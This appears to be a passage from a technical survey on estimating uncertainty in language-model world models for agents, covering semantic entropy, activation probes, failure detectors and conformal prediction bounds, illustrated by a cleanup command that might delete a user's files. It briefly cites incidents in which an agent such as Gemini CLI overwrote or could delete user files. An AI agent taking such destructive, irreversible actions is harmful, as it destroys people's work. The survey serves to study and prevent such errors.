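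Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, including biology and school mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings and 0.70 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true. They claimed only that semantic entropy detects *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that change with the random seed. Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024) that "this new method won't catch" consistent mistakes.

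Those models are now several generations old. For newer ones, how useful sampling is depends heavily on the questions and on what other measures go into the uncertainty score. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Agreement among their samples predicted correctness better as the number of samples grew, and combining agreement with the models' stated confidence worked better still.

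*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) got a much worse result on TruthfulQA, where semantic entropy with five samples per question had an AUROC of 0.58. Average entropy was higher for wrong answers (0.115) than for right ones (0.060), but the difference was too small to be of much use. TruthfulQA is a hard case by design, because its questions target common misconceptions that the training text repeats.

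### Errors that every sample repeats

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2025) that separates self-consistent errors from inconsistent ones. They drew fifteen samples per question and called an error self-consistent if all fifteen gave the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88 and self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.46.

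The 0.46 follows almost from the definition. If all samples agree, the entropy is at its minimum, so a right answer can at best tie with the wrong one, and an AUROC above 0.5 is impossible. What matters in practice is how common such errors are. AUROC is an average over wrong predictions, so if a share $w$ of them is self-consistent, and the right answers used for comparison are the same, the overall figure is

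$$0.46\,w + 0.88\,(1-w)$$

This is 0.80 if a fifth of the errors are self-consistent, 0.67 if half are, and 0.54 if four fifths are.

Sampling doesn't obviously detect errors better in more capable models. Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors, which a model repeats across samples, stayed as common or became more common as models grew. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* compared repeated samples from a model with its weights held fixed and found that reasoning made the model's errors more consistent. A newer model may well make fewer mistakes overall while sampling detects a smaller share of them.

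Language models used as world models probably make many errors of this kind, as when they left out background workflows in the ServiceNow tests. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) gives a small example from programming. Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that looped backwards through a list in different ways, and all three left the last element out of the total. They landed in one group, so the entropy stayed low. (Other models often make different mistakes, so comparing models can expose some of these errors.)

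*Evaluating Escalation Signals* suggests that word probabilities could in principle detect a consistently wrong answer, if the model gives its own words a low probability. This seems unlikely to help much, because when a model expresses the same meaning every time, low word probabilities mostly reflect the many ways of phrasing that meaning.

### Grouping predictions by their effect

An outcome prediction describes a change to someone's files, so each group of sampled predictions should correspond to a different change. With trivia questions, two answers either mean the same thing or they don't, and grouping them wrongly rarely does harm.

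Two-way entailment partly solves this problem. "The temporary files and the user logs will go" entails "the temporary files will go", but the second doesn't entail the first, so they go in separate groups. A one-way test could merge them and drop the prediction that the logs will be deleted. But an entailment model trained on ordinary sentences might still classify "deletes everything in `scratch`" and "deletes the temporary files in `scratch`" as paraphrases, which would be a serious mistake if `scratch` contains a thesis.

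The opposite mistake also happens. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some samples gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998, so the method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Ten predictions of slightly different amounts of freed space could likewise fall into ten groups and give the maximum entropy.

Researchers who work on program-writing models have gone furthest in comparing samples by their effects instead of their wording. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) distinguishes lexical, algorithmic and functional disagreement, since two programs can look different, or use different methods, and still compute the same thing. *Code-MUE* (2026) runs the sampled programs and measures how much their behavior agrees. An agent could test a deletion this way only in a disposable copy of the system.

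The agent can ask for predictions in a form that a program can compare, such as a list of file paths with "deleted", "changed" or "created" next to each. The grouping step then needs no entailment model and can ignore timestamps and process numbers. When the lists are long, every sample may differ from every other by a file or two, so counting how often each file's predicted change appears is more informative than grouping whole lists. If `thesis_draft_old.docx` appears among the deletions in two samples out of ten, the agent can ask about that file.

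*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) offers a different criterion, which its developers use to train world models and not to measure uncertainty. Two states count as equivalent if the agent would choose its next actions with the same probabilities in both:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid h_t, \hat s_t) = \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, s_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $h_t$ the history, $\hat s_t$ the predicted state and $s_t$ the real one. Grouped this way, 1.9 GB and 2.0 GB fall together, and "user logs too" forms its own group if it would make the agent stop. An agent that attaches no value to the logs would carry on in both cases and merge the two groups. The criterion is therefore only as good as the agent's judgement of harm.

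Predicted web pages are harder still, because each contains hundreds of statements. Farquhar and colleagues had the same problem with biographies written by GPT-4, so they broke each biography into separate claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, drew three new answers per question, and averaged the entropy over the questions. Across 150 claims about 21 people, this did better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. A web agent could apply this procedure only to the claims its decision depends on, such as whether a button submits the order or only opens a summary.

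### When a small group matters most

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups. It stays at 0.80 if "command fails" gets two samples and "user logs too" gets one, although the second outcome is far worse than the first. Other splits rank the risks in the wrong order:

| Only temporary files | User logs too | Command fails | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
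| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.69 |

An agent that stops to check whenever entropy exceeds 0.5 would stop in the last case, where neither predicted outcome does any damage, but not in the third, where one sample in ten predicts that the user will lose the logs.

A better rule weights each group by the loss $\ell(c)$ from its outcome $c$. The agent should check when $\sum_c p(c)\,\ell(c)$ is greater than the cost of checking, assuming that the check would prevent the loss. Suppose the logs are worth $500 and listing the folder costs a cent. The expected loss is $100 in the first row, $50 in the second and third, and nothing in the fourth. These amounts treat the uncalibrated shares of samples as if they were probabilities. But even if the true chance of losing the logs in the third row were a hundredth of the share, the expected loss would be 50 cents, so the agent should still check.

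The rule can only weigh outcomes that appear in the samples, and rare ones often don't. If the model gives "user logs too" a probability of 5%, the agent would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even if ten samples all agree, the model's probability of predicting something else could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

Asking the model to list what could go wrong may find rare outcomes with less computation than sampling until one appears. The world model in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) does something similar without a special request. On customer-service tasks, its reasoning covers several replies the customer might give before it predicts one likely reply. If it predicted the same reply each time, an agent that compared only the final predictions would miss the alternatives in the reasoning.

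Several outcomes can also be possible in reality, as with a customer's reply, and then disagreement among the samples may be correct.

### What tests on world models measure

All the AUROC figures above come from questions with known answers. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes sampling methods as aimed mainly at single-turn prediction. No published experiment seems to have sampled several next-state predictions on web, terminal or text-game tasks and tested whether disagreement among them identifies the wrong ones.

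Work on text-based world models has mostly measured accuracy. In *From Word to World* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state correctly 57% of the time in a text game about science experiments, and 73% of the time after seeing three examples. On a simulated shopping site, the accuracy of language models given a few examples levelled off at around 55%. The world model in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* predicted 84–86% of observations word for word in the same science game. It identified 99% of the commands the game would reject, but only about 74% of the steps that would end an episode, which an agent can't undo.

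Some web agents attach a number to each predicted page, but not to measure how uncertain the prediction is. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), a judge model reads the predicted page and scores the action 0, 0.5 or 1 for how far it would complete the task, so a confident but wrong prediction of success would get a 1.

*MLE-World*, the model that predicts what a machine-learning program will print, comes closest to the missing experiment, but it doesn't sample. Its developers trained it to begin every prediction with a single symbol for the type of outcome, which is a clean run or one of several dozen kinds of error. The probabilities of that first symbol form a distribution over groups of outcomes, and the largest probability is the confidence score. The outcomes are thus grouped by effect in advance, and the agent gets the whole distribution from one model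 call.

On 1,700 new programs, the model predicted the type of outcome correctly 86% of the time and the output 78% of the time. When the developers sorted the programs into five equal groups by confidence, accuracy rose with confidence. They then let an agent rely on confident predictions and run a program only when confidence was low or the program had a new best predicted score. This cut running time by 30–40% with about the same results. In a separate test, the agent did about as well as one that skipped runs at random and needed 19% less running time, so the confidence score evidently helps to choose which predictions to trust.

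These results come from new programs for 17 tasks used in training. On three tasks left out of training, only 53% of the predicted outputs were right. MLE-World is worst at predicting which programs will run out of time. The agent never runs a program that MLE-World predicts will do so, so these predictions are not corrected when they are wrong.

For a deletion, the agent would have to respond to low confidence in the opposite way, by checking the files or asking the user instead of running the command. Trusting a confident but wrong prediction could also do more harm with a deletion, because the user could lose files, while MLE-World's agent loses some search time.

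### The cost of asking ten times

Ten samples require roughly ten times as much generated text as one. With ten samples each, an agent that compares five candidate actions needs 50 predictions per decision, or 250 if it follows each candidate for five steps. The agent can generate samples in parallel, so the delay grows less than the amount of text. In *LProp* (2026), which scores whole runs of an agent, each sampling method needed ten complete runs.

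Grouping the answers by meaning adds less computation than sampling them. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group, so ten matching answers need nine comparisons, each made in both directions. Their entailment model had 1.5 billion parameters, making it much smaller than the model that wrote the answers. Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5 for this step, so every comparison calls a large model.

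Taking fewer samples saves money but makes it easier to miss disagreement. If a model predicts three different outcomes with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two samples will agree 54% of the time, while ten samples will all agree less than 3% of the time.

Other methods avoid repeated sampling. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) calculates a score from how often a model hedges and verifies its work in its written reasoning. The score's AUROC rose from 0.77 for a 4-billion-parameter model to 0.84 for a 120-billion-parameter one, while semantic entropy improved less steadily with size. Semantic entropy probes estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activations. MLE-World's opening symbol takes less computation to use than either method, but it requires a large set of recorded outcomes and a predefined list of outcome types.

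An agent can also limit repeated sampling to actions that it can't undo. If 5 of 200 commands delete or overwrite something, predicting those ten times each and the rest once takes 245 predictions, compared with 2,000 for sampling every command ten times. The agent then has to recognize which commands are dangerous before it predicts their effects. That is easy for `rm`, but an ordinary move command destroyed the files in the Gemini CLI incident.

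## Reading error signals from a model's internal activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that estimates how likely a language model's outcome prediction is to be wrong, using the model's internal activations as it writes. It doesn't require drawing further samples from the model.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, each list has 4,096 entries. The model uses these numbers to choose its next token, but they can also contain information that never appears in the text.

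### Training a probe

1. Collect predictions that the model has made, and label each one right or wrong.
2. For each prediction, save the activation vector $h$ at one chosen layer and token.
3. Fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ in
$$p(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$
so that the result is high for wrong predictions and low for right ones.
4. At run time, put the activations of each new prediction into the same formula. If $w\cdot h + b$ is −2 the probe outputs 12%, and if it is 1 the probe outputs 73%.

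More complicated classifiers add little. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares this formula with small neural networks on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and finds almost the same AUROC for both at each layer.

The best layer for reading error signals is usually in the middle or later part of the network. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that the last layers mostly serve to predict the next token, which may have more to do with grammar than with whether the answer is right.

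How well a probe detects errors depends on which token it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that the signal was strongest at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one 7-billion-parameter model, moving the probe from the last token to the answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. In the cleanup prediction, the corresponding tokens would be those that name what the command will delete. A probe can also read the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. This gives the earliest warning, but the score is the same whatever the model then predicts.

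The labels for outcome predictions can come from the agent's own experience. But the agent gets no labels for actions it decided against, and few for deletions if it rarely deletes anything.

Probes also require access to the activations. A company that only sends text to someone else's model can't train a probe on it, though the model's developer can.

### From trivia to other tasks

An early relative of the probe appears in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The researchers drew 30 answers to each trivia question from a model with 52 billion parameters. If 20 were right, they entered the question in the training data 20 times as known and 10 times as unknown. They then gave the model an extra output for P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, and trained the whole model along with it. (An ordinary probe leaves the model unchanged.) The table shows the AUROC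 for separating questions the model usually answered correctly from the rest:

| Tested on | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing last words (LAMBADA) | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The four kinds of task in the last column are those in the first four rows, so school mathematics was new in both cases. More varied training raised the AUROC on school mathematics, but it stayed well below the others.

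Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small network on a model's activations as it read true and false statements, a method that *Truth is Universal* (2024) summarizes. To test whether such probes find a general signal of truth, Orgad and colleagues later trained probes on each of ten datasets and tried them on the others. The probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Otherwise, they rarely did better than a score that needs no training and is based on the answer token the model was least confident about.

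Kossen and colleagues trained probes with labels that don't require knowing the right answers. Their *semantic entropy probes* learn to predict from one answer whether ten samples would disagree in meaning. On familiar tasks, these probes did about as well as probes trained on correctness. On new tasks they did better, by 8 to 10 points of AUROC for short answers and 2 to 6 for longer ones, but they didn't match actual sampling. They also share sampling's main weakness, since a mistake that the model repeats in all ten samples is labeled "low entropy" in training.

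Probes tested on the dataset they were trained on have not clearly improved much since 2022. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.87 for ordinary probes in this setting, about what P(IK) reached on trivia in 2022, although the models and tests differ.

### Probes for tool calls

An agent operates other programs through tool calls, which name a program and the values to give it. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) gave 750 requests to each of 18 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They labelled a call wrong if, for example, it used a tool that doesn't exist, left out a required value or filled in a wrong one. Their probe looks for these errors in the model's internal activations at the last token of the finished call, so an agent could use it to stop the call before it runs.

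Among models that got more than 80% of their calls right, most probes had an AUROC above 0.80. Probes for 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those for models of around 8 billion. When Yeats and colleagues trained probes on some kinds of error and tested them on others, the AUROC was still above 0.75 for many models. This is encouraging because checking a call's format can't catch a wrong value of the right type, such as `scratch_old` in place of `scratch`.

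Still, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would raise many false alarms. If the scores of right and wrong calls both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that catches 90% of the wrong calls also stops 54% of the right ones. With an AUROC of 0.95, it would stop 15%. The test was also small and simple. A model with 80% accuracy makes only 150 wrong calls in 750, and the requests involved no long conversations.

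The labels are a bigger limitation for an agent meant to avoid harm, because they record whether each call matches the one the user's request required and don't cover the call's effects. If the user asks the agent to delete `scratch`, a command that deletes `scratch` is labeled correct even if the folder contains the only copy of someone's results. A probe for that error would need labels based on outcome predictions.

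### Probes for robot actions

*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each step $\tau$, the detector takes the activations $e_\tau$ from the model's last layer. A small network $g$ turns them into a score, and the detector adds up the scores so far:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

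Training needs only one label per run, success or failure, and no record of when a run went wrong. It pushes the sum up in failed runs and down in successful ones. A second version replaces the sum with a network that has a memory. Both versions raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that depends on the time step. The researchers set this threshold from successful runs, so the guarantee, like UNISafe's, limits false alarms but not missed failures.

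Averaged over four combinations of robot model and simulated test, the summing version had an AUROC of 0.81 on tasks from its training data and 0.78 on new tasks. Scores based on the model's output token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.62 on new tasks. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step, whereas drawing ten actions instead of one made one robot model take 2.2 times as long.

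These AUROC figures use the highest score in the whole run, which can come after the robot has already failed. In two of the simulated examples, the alarm went off only after the robot had missed its grasp and moved on to the placing step. On a real arm, alarms came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. The researchers also marked by hand when failed runs went wrong, and report that the detector can identify failures early in a run, "potentially before the failure happens".

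A late alarm can still limit the damage when it happens in steps. Gemini CLI overwrote the user's files one at a time, so an alarm after the first would have saved the rest. A late alarm would not help if a single command deleted a home directory.

### Errors the model represents but does not report

Probes are useful because a model's activations may reveal an error that its output doesn't show. Orgad and colleagues tested this by sampling 30 answers per question and having a probe choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of trivia questions, including questions that the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right. The activations evidently contained information about the right answer, which the model mostly didn't use.

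Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, used five model variants with 3 to 8 billion parameters and planted mistakes in chains of arithmetic, where each step uses the previous result. The best probes recognized chains containing a planted mistake with an AUROC above 0.98. The models' stated confidence was useless by comparison because it took only two values, and the error rate was about the same at both.

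But the same probes couldn't predict which of the corrupted chains would end in a wrong answer. There the AUROC was close to 0.5. Applied to a rollout, such a probe might correctly detect that an earlier predicted state was wrong without revealing whether the prediction about the deletion was wrong too. That would still be a good reason to look at the real state. (Planted mistakes may also be easier to detect than a model's own, because the model would often not have made them itself.)

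Detecting an error doesn't make it easy to correct. When Goel and colleagues asked models to recheck answers that the probe had flagged, the models made right answers wrong about as often as they corrected wrong ones. Generating several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest probe score worked better. On Llama-3.1-8B, this made no correct chains wrong, but it corrected only four. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that shifting the activations along the probe's direction failed to correct errors in all seven models tested. For now, an agent with a high probe score would probably do better to check the files or ask the user than to try to correct its prediction.

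### Difficult tasks and wrong predictions

A probe can also get a high AUROC by recognizing difficult tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks, each attempted ten times by the same agent. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose every attempt at the easy task gets a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task gets 0.9. Of the 100 pairs of a failed and a successful attempt, the score ranks 81 correctly and one incorrectly. The other 18 pairs are ties between attempts at the same task, and each counts as half correct. The AUROC is therefore 0.90, even though the score can't distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task.

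AUROC measures how often a predictor ranks a failed attempt as more likely to fail than a successful one. In large benchmarks, almost all of these pairs come from different tasks, so the usual AUROC measures almost only comparisons between tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same task by the same model. They tested several kinds of failure predictor, including probes on two open models that had attempted 500 programming tasks ten times each. All the predictors were weak early in a run, with AUROCs within a task between 0.50 and 0.55. Stopping bad runs early was worthwhile only once the AUROC reached around 0.84 to 0.93.

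This doesn't show that a probe would fail on a single outcome prediction. Whether a long programming run succeeds depends partly on things that haven't happened by the fifth turn, while a prediction about the next command is already right or wrong when the model writes it. But the study by Yeats and colleagues has only one call per request from each model, so their probes may mostly be detecting difficult requests. The real-robot test of *SAFE* is less open to this problem because it used 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task, so a score that only identified the task would get an AUROC of 0.5. The summing version did best of the methods compared in that test.

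*PARALLAX* (2026) proposes a check for whether the wording of the test cases gives the answer away. It compares the probe with a classifier given only a numerical summary of the text. If their AUROCs differ by less than 0.05, the probe's result may come from the wording, so its high score isn't good evidence of a signal specific to the model's activations.

A score for the difficulty of a task can't help an agent choose between two ways to clear the same disk, because the agent needs to know which of its two predictions is wrong. But the score can help an agent decide whether to list a folder before it predicts anything. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a probe reading six models' activations before they answered could predict whether they would fail without a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.

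### Errors that nothing in the model represents

The activations depend only on the model's weights and the text it has processed. If a colleague starts storing results in `scratch` but the model's input and prediction don't change, a probe's score stays the same, as does disagreement within an ensemble. This is true whichever layer, token or training data the probe uses. At best, the probe can learn an average error rate. If predictions about folders with the same description are wrong 3% of the time, it can output 3% for each of those predictions.

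Activations can also fail to reveal an error when the model had enough information to avoid it. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated two kinds of factual mistake. Some are guesses about subjects the model has learned little about. Others come from a strong but misleading association, as when a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". To tell them apart, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's output changed. A large change meant the mistake relied on an association with the subject.

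Cheang and colleagues' probes on Llama-3-8B distinguished guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of up to 0.93. For mistakes based on associations, the best AUROC was 0.69, even with probes trained on that kind of mistake. The model arrives at "Chicago" in much the same way whether the question is where Obama was born or where he once studied, so its activations look similar when it is right and when it is wrong. Association-based mistakes made up 16% of all errors, but about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects.

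The cleanup prediction is probably more like "Chicago" than like a guess about an obscure person. Folders called `scratch` usually do contain temporary files, and a model that has learned this will predict "only temporary files" in the same way whether it is right or wrong. A probe trained on the outcomes of many deletions on the same system might still help, because its labels can contain information the model lacks. For example, it could learn that predictions about one department's folders are often wrong, if the activations identify the department. But the probe, like the model, would be out of date as soon as another department changed where it stores its results.

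## Conformal prediction sets for the outcome of an action

None of the uncertainty scores described so far comes with a stated error rate. *Conformal prediction* provides one by using past errors to calculate an error bound. The method works with any world model, even an inaccurate one, but it depends on a condition that an agent can easily break by choosing its own actions.

### From past errors to a set of outcomes

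The usual version is *split conformal prediction*, which splits the recorded cases between training and calibration. For an agent, the algorithm in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) works as follows.

1. Train the world model, then leave it unchanged.
2. Collect $n$ calibration cases that played no part in the training. Each consists of a situation, an action and the true outcome.
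3. Predict each outcome and compute a score $s_i$ that is larger the worse the prediction was.
4. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. Call it $\hat q$. If $k$ is larger than $n$, set $\hat q$ to infinity.
5. For a new action, include every outcome whose score would be at most $\hat q$.

Suppose an agent has records of 99 cleanup commands and wants a 90% bound, so $n = 99$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $k = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$. Each command's score is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual amounts of space freed. If the 90th smallest score is 0.3 GB, a prediction of 2 GB becomes "between 1.7 and 2.3 GB".

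A list of affected files needs a different score. The world model gives every file a probability of changing, such as the share of sampled predictions that mention it. The score for each calibration command is 1 minus the lowest probability among the files that actually changed. If the 90th score is 0.97, the list for a new command contains every file with a predicted probability of at least 3%. With 90% probability, no file outside the list will change.

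Such a list can be too long to be useful. If at least 10 of the 99 calibration commands changed a file that the model never mentioned, the 90th score is 1, and the list has to include every file on the disk. The language models in the ServiceNow tests almost never predicted the full list of changes, so a 90% bound for them would probably have to include every possible change.

The agent can also use the earlier uncertainty scores to widen the sets for doubtful predictions. It divides each past error by the ensemble's disagreement about that case. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2, a routine command with a disagreement of 0.1 GB gets a bound of ±0.2 GB, and an obscure one with a disagreement of 1 GB gets ±2 GB. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) uses a similar method for robots. A second network learns the shape of the error region around each predicted latent state, and conformal prediction determines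 the region's size. A poor uncertainty score makes some sets too wide and others too narrow, but the overall coverage is still 90%.

### Why the 90th score is enough

The proof takes only a few lines, which *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) restates. It assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the 99 calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Ties aside, it is at most the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. In general,

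$$P(s_{\text{new}} \le \hat q) \ge \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

This argument doesn't depend on how accurate the model is or how its errors are distributed. Independent cases from one unchanging source are always exchangeable. Cases from the model's training data usually aren't exchangeable with new ones, because a model tends to make smaller errors on examples it was trained on.

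The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the agent might have collected. The coverage from any one set varies around the target according to a beta distribution (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*). With 99 cases, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky agent could keep using a "90%" bound that covers only 85% of outcomes. With 999 cases, it is about 1 point.

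### Bounds for a whole rollout

Researchers treat each recorded trajectory as one calibration case, because whole trajectories can be exchangeable. The steps within a single rollout are not exchangeable, because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) calibrates each step separately and divides the tolerated miss rate among the steps. The probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the miss probabilities for each step, so a total miss rate of 10% over 20 steps leaves 0.5% per step. A finite bound requires $k \le n$, which means $(n+1) \times 0.005 \ge 1$, so the agent needs at least 199 calibration trajectories.

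Cleaveland and colleagues avoid the division by giving each trajectory a single score, its largest weighted error:

$$R = \max_{t}\; w_t\,\lVert Y_t - \hat Y_t\rVert$$

Here $Y_t$ is the true state at step $t$, $\hat Y_t$ is the predicted one, and $w_t$ is a weight. If $R \le \hat q$, the error is at most $\hat q / w_t$ at every step, so one calibration covers the whole rollout. For a 10% miss rate, 9 trajectories are now enough to give a finite bound. But that bound is the largest of the nine scores, and the chance that its true coverage is below 80% is $0.8^9 \approx 13\%$.

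Errors usually grow along a rollout, so with equal weights, the large errors at the end would also determine the bound for the first step. Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights that minimize the threshold on a separate set of trajectories, so that the remaining trajectories stay exchangeable with new cases.

In a test on simulated pedestrians, with 20 positions predicted over 2.5 seconds and a target of 95%, the method's regions contained the entire true path in 95.6% of cases. Dividing the allowed miss rate among the steps instead gave 99.5%, but the regions were much larger, which leaves a planner less room to move. For the altitude of a simulated fighter jet over 25 steps, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%.

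### Planning around the bound

A planner uses such a region by keeping the robot away from every position inside it. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a pedestrian, and the bound on the error in the pedestrian's predicted position is 0.3 m. The planner by Lindemann and colleagues then keeps the robot 0.8 m from the predicted position. If the prediction is off by no more than 0.3 m, the true distance is at least 0.5 m. The planner calculates a new route at every step, because bounds on the distant future are so wide that there may be no acceptable route. Other planners instead calibrate sets of candidate actions, and ask a person for help when a set contains more than one action.

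Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't affect how pedestrians move. This is roughly true of a cautious car, but the assumption excludes outcomes that the robot causes. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the robot's own motion. It calibrates the gap between the trajectory a simplified model predicts and the one the robot follows, then adds this gap to the safety margins.

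*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) does this with a world model that predicts latent states from camera images. The task is to park a car or a truck with a trailer in simulation. A small network translates the predicted latent states into positions and angles, and the method uses 1,000 recorded trajectories to set a 95% bound on their errors over 24 or 32 steps of 0.2 seconds. This bound forms a tube around the predicted path. A shield then keeps as much of each plan as possible, provided that every position in the tube is safe and the vehicle could still stop safely afterwards.

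Each version of the system attempted 96 parking tasks in each of three settings. The table gives the share of successful attempts:

| Version | Car | Truck and trailer | Car, photorealistic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Shield that checks only the predicted path | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| Shield that checks the whole tube | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |

The truck behaved unsafely in 34.4% of attempts without the shield. With the full shield, none of the 288 attempts across all settings were unsafe, which is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 1%. The shield that checked only the predicted path still allowed some unsafe attempts with both the car and the truck, so the tube apparently helps prevent them.

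The 95% guarantee applies only to a single plan that the vehicle follows without replanning, but the tested vehicles replanned every 0.2 seconds. It covers errors in predicted motion but not errors in the map of obstacles that the system derives from the image. Kim and colleagues also calibrated on recorded actions by experts and controllers, while the planner chose from hundreds of its own candidates.

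For language models, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, use conformal prediction to decide when an agent should follow its world model. The agent first writes a tool call. Qwen-AgentWorld, used as the world model, then proposes a revised call and predicts its consequences. The agent adopts the revision only if

$$S - B - \xi > 0$$

where $S$ is the predicted advantage of the revision, $B$ is a conformal bound on the world model's error about that advantage, and $\xi$ allows for random variation among repeated predictions. This compares the error with what is at stake. A large error doesn't matter if the revision is better by an even larger amount, while a tiny one can reverse the order of two nearly equal actions.

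In a function-calling test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reportedly succeeded in 69% of tasks on its own, 23% when it adopted every revision, and 78% with this rule. But the published tables contradict one another. A simpler rule adopted 99.5% of the same revisions and supposedly succeeded in 35% of tasks. That is 12 points higher than adopting every revision, which is impossible if the two rules differ on only 0.5% of tasks. These figures are therefore weak evidence, but the mathematical results in *Dual-Frontier* don't depend on them.

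### When the misses are the harmful cases

The guarantee is for *marginal* coverage, an average over all the situations the agent meets. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and 20 of them involve harmful mispredictions. A 90% guarantee permits about 100 misses, in which the prediction set doesn't contain the actual outcome, and these may include all 20 harmful mispredictions. Harmful mispredictions may even be overrepresented among the misses, since a miss is by definition a case with an unusually large score. A wrong prediction is not a miss if the set still contains the actual outcome. For example, if the model predicts "only temporary files" but the outcome is "user logs too", a set that contains both still warns the agent.

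Misses can also be more common among the predictions an agent acts on than among all its predictions. Zhu and colleagues show that if the agent adopts a share $p$ of the proposed revisions, and the overall probability of adopting a harmful or useless one is at most $r$, then up to $r/p$ of the adopted revisions can be harmful or useless. With $r = 5\%$ and $p = 20\%$, that is up to a quarter of them.

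An agent would ideally have *conditional* coverage, meaning a 90% probability of containing the true outcome in each particular situation:

$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x$$

No useful method can guarantee coverage in each particular situation, called conditional coverage, without further assumptions. According to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), any algorithm that achieved it for all possible distributions would have to produce intervals of infinite expected length whenever situations vary continuously. The calibration data then almost surely contain no case exactly like the present one, so they can't rule out that the environment behaves differently in this situation. Only a set containing every possible outcome would be safe. If outcomes change smoothly from one situation to the next, nearby cases become informative,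 and conditional coverage is possible in the limit of unlimited data. File systems don't meet this condition, since changing one character in a path can mean a different folder.

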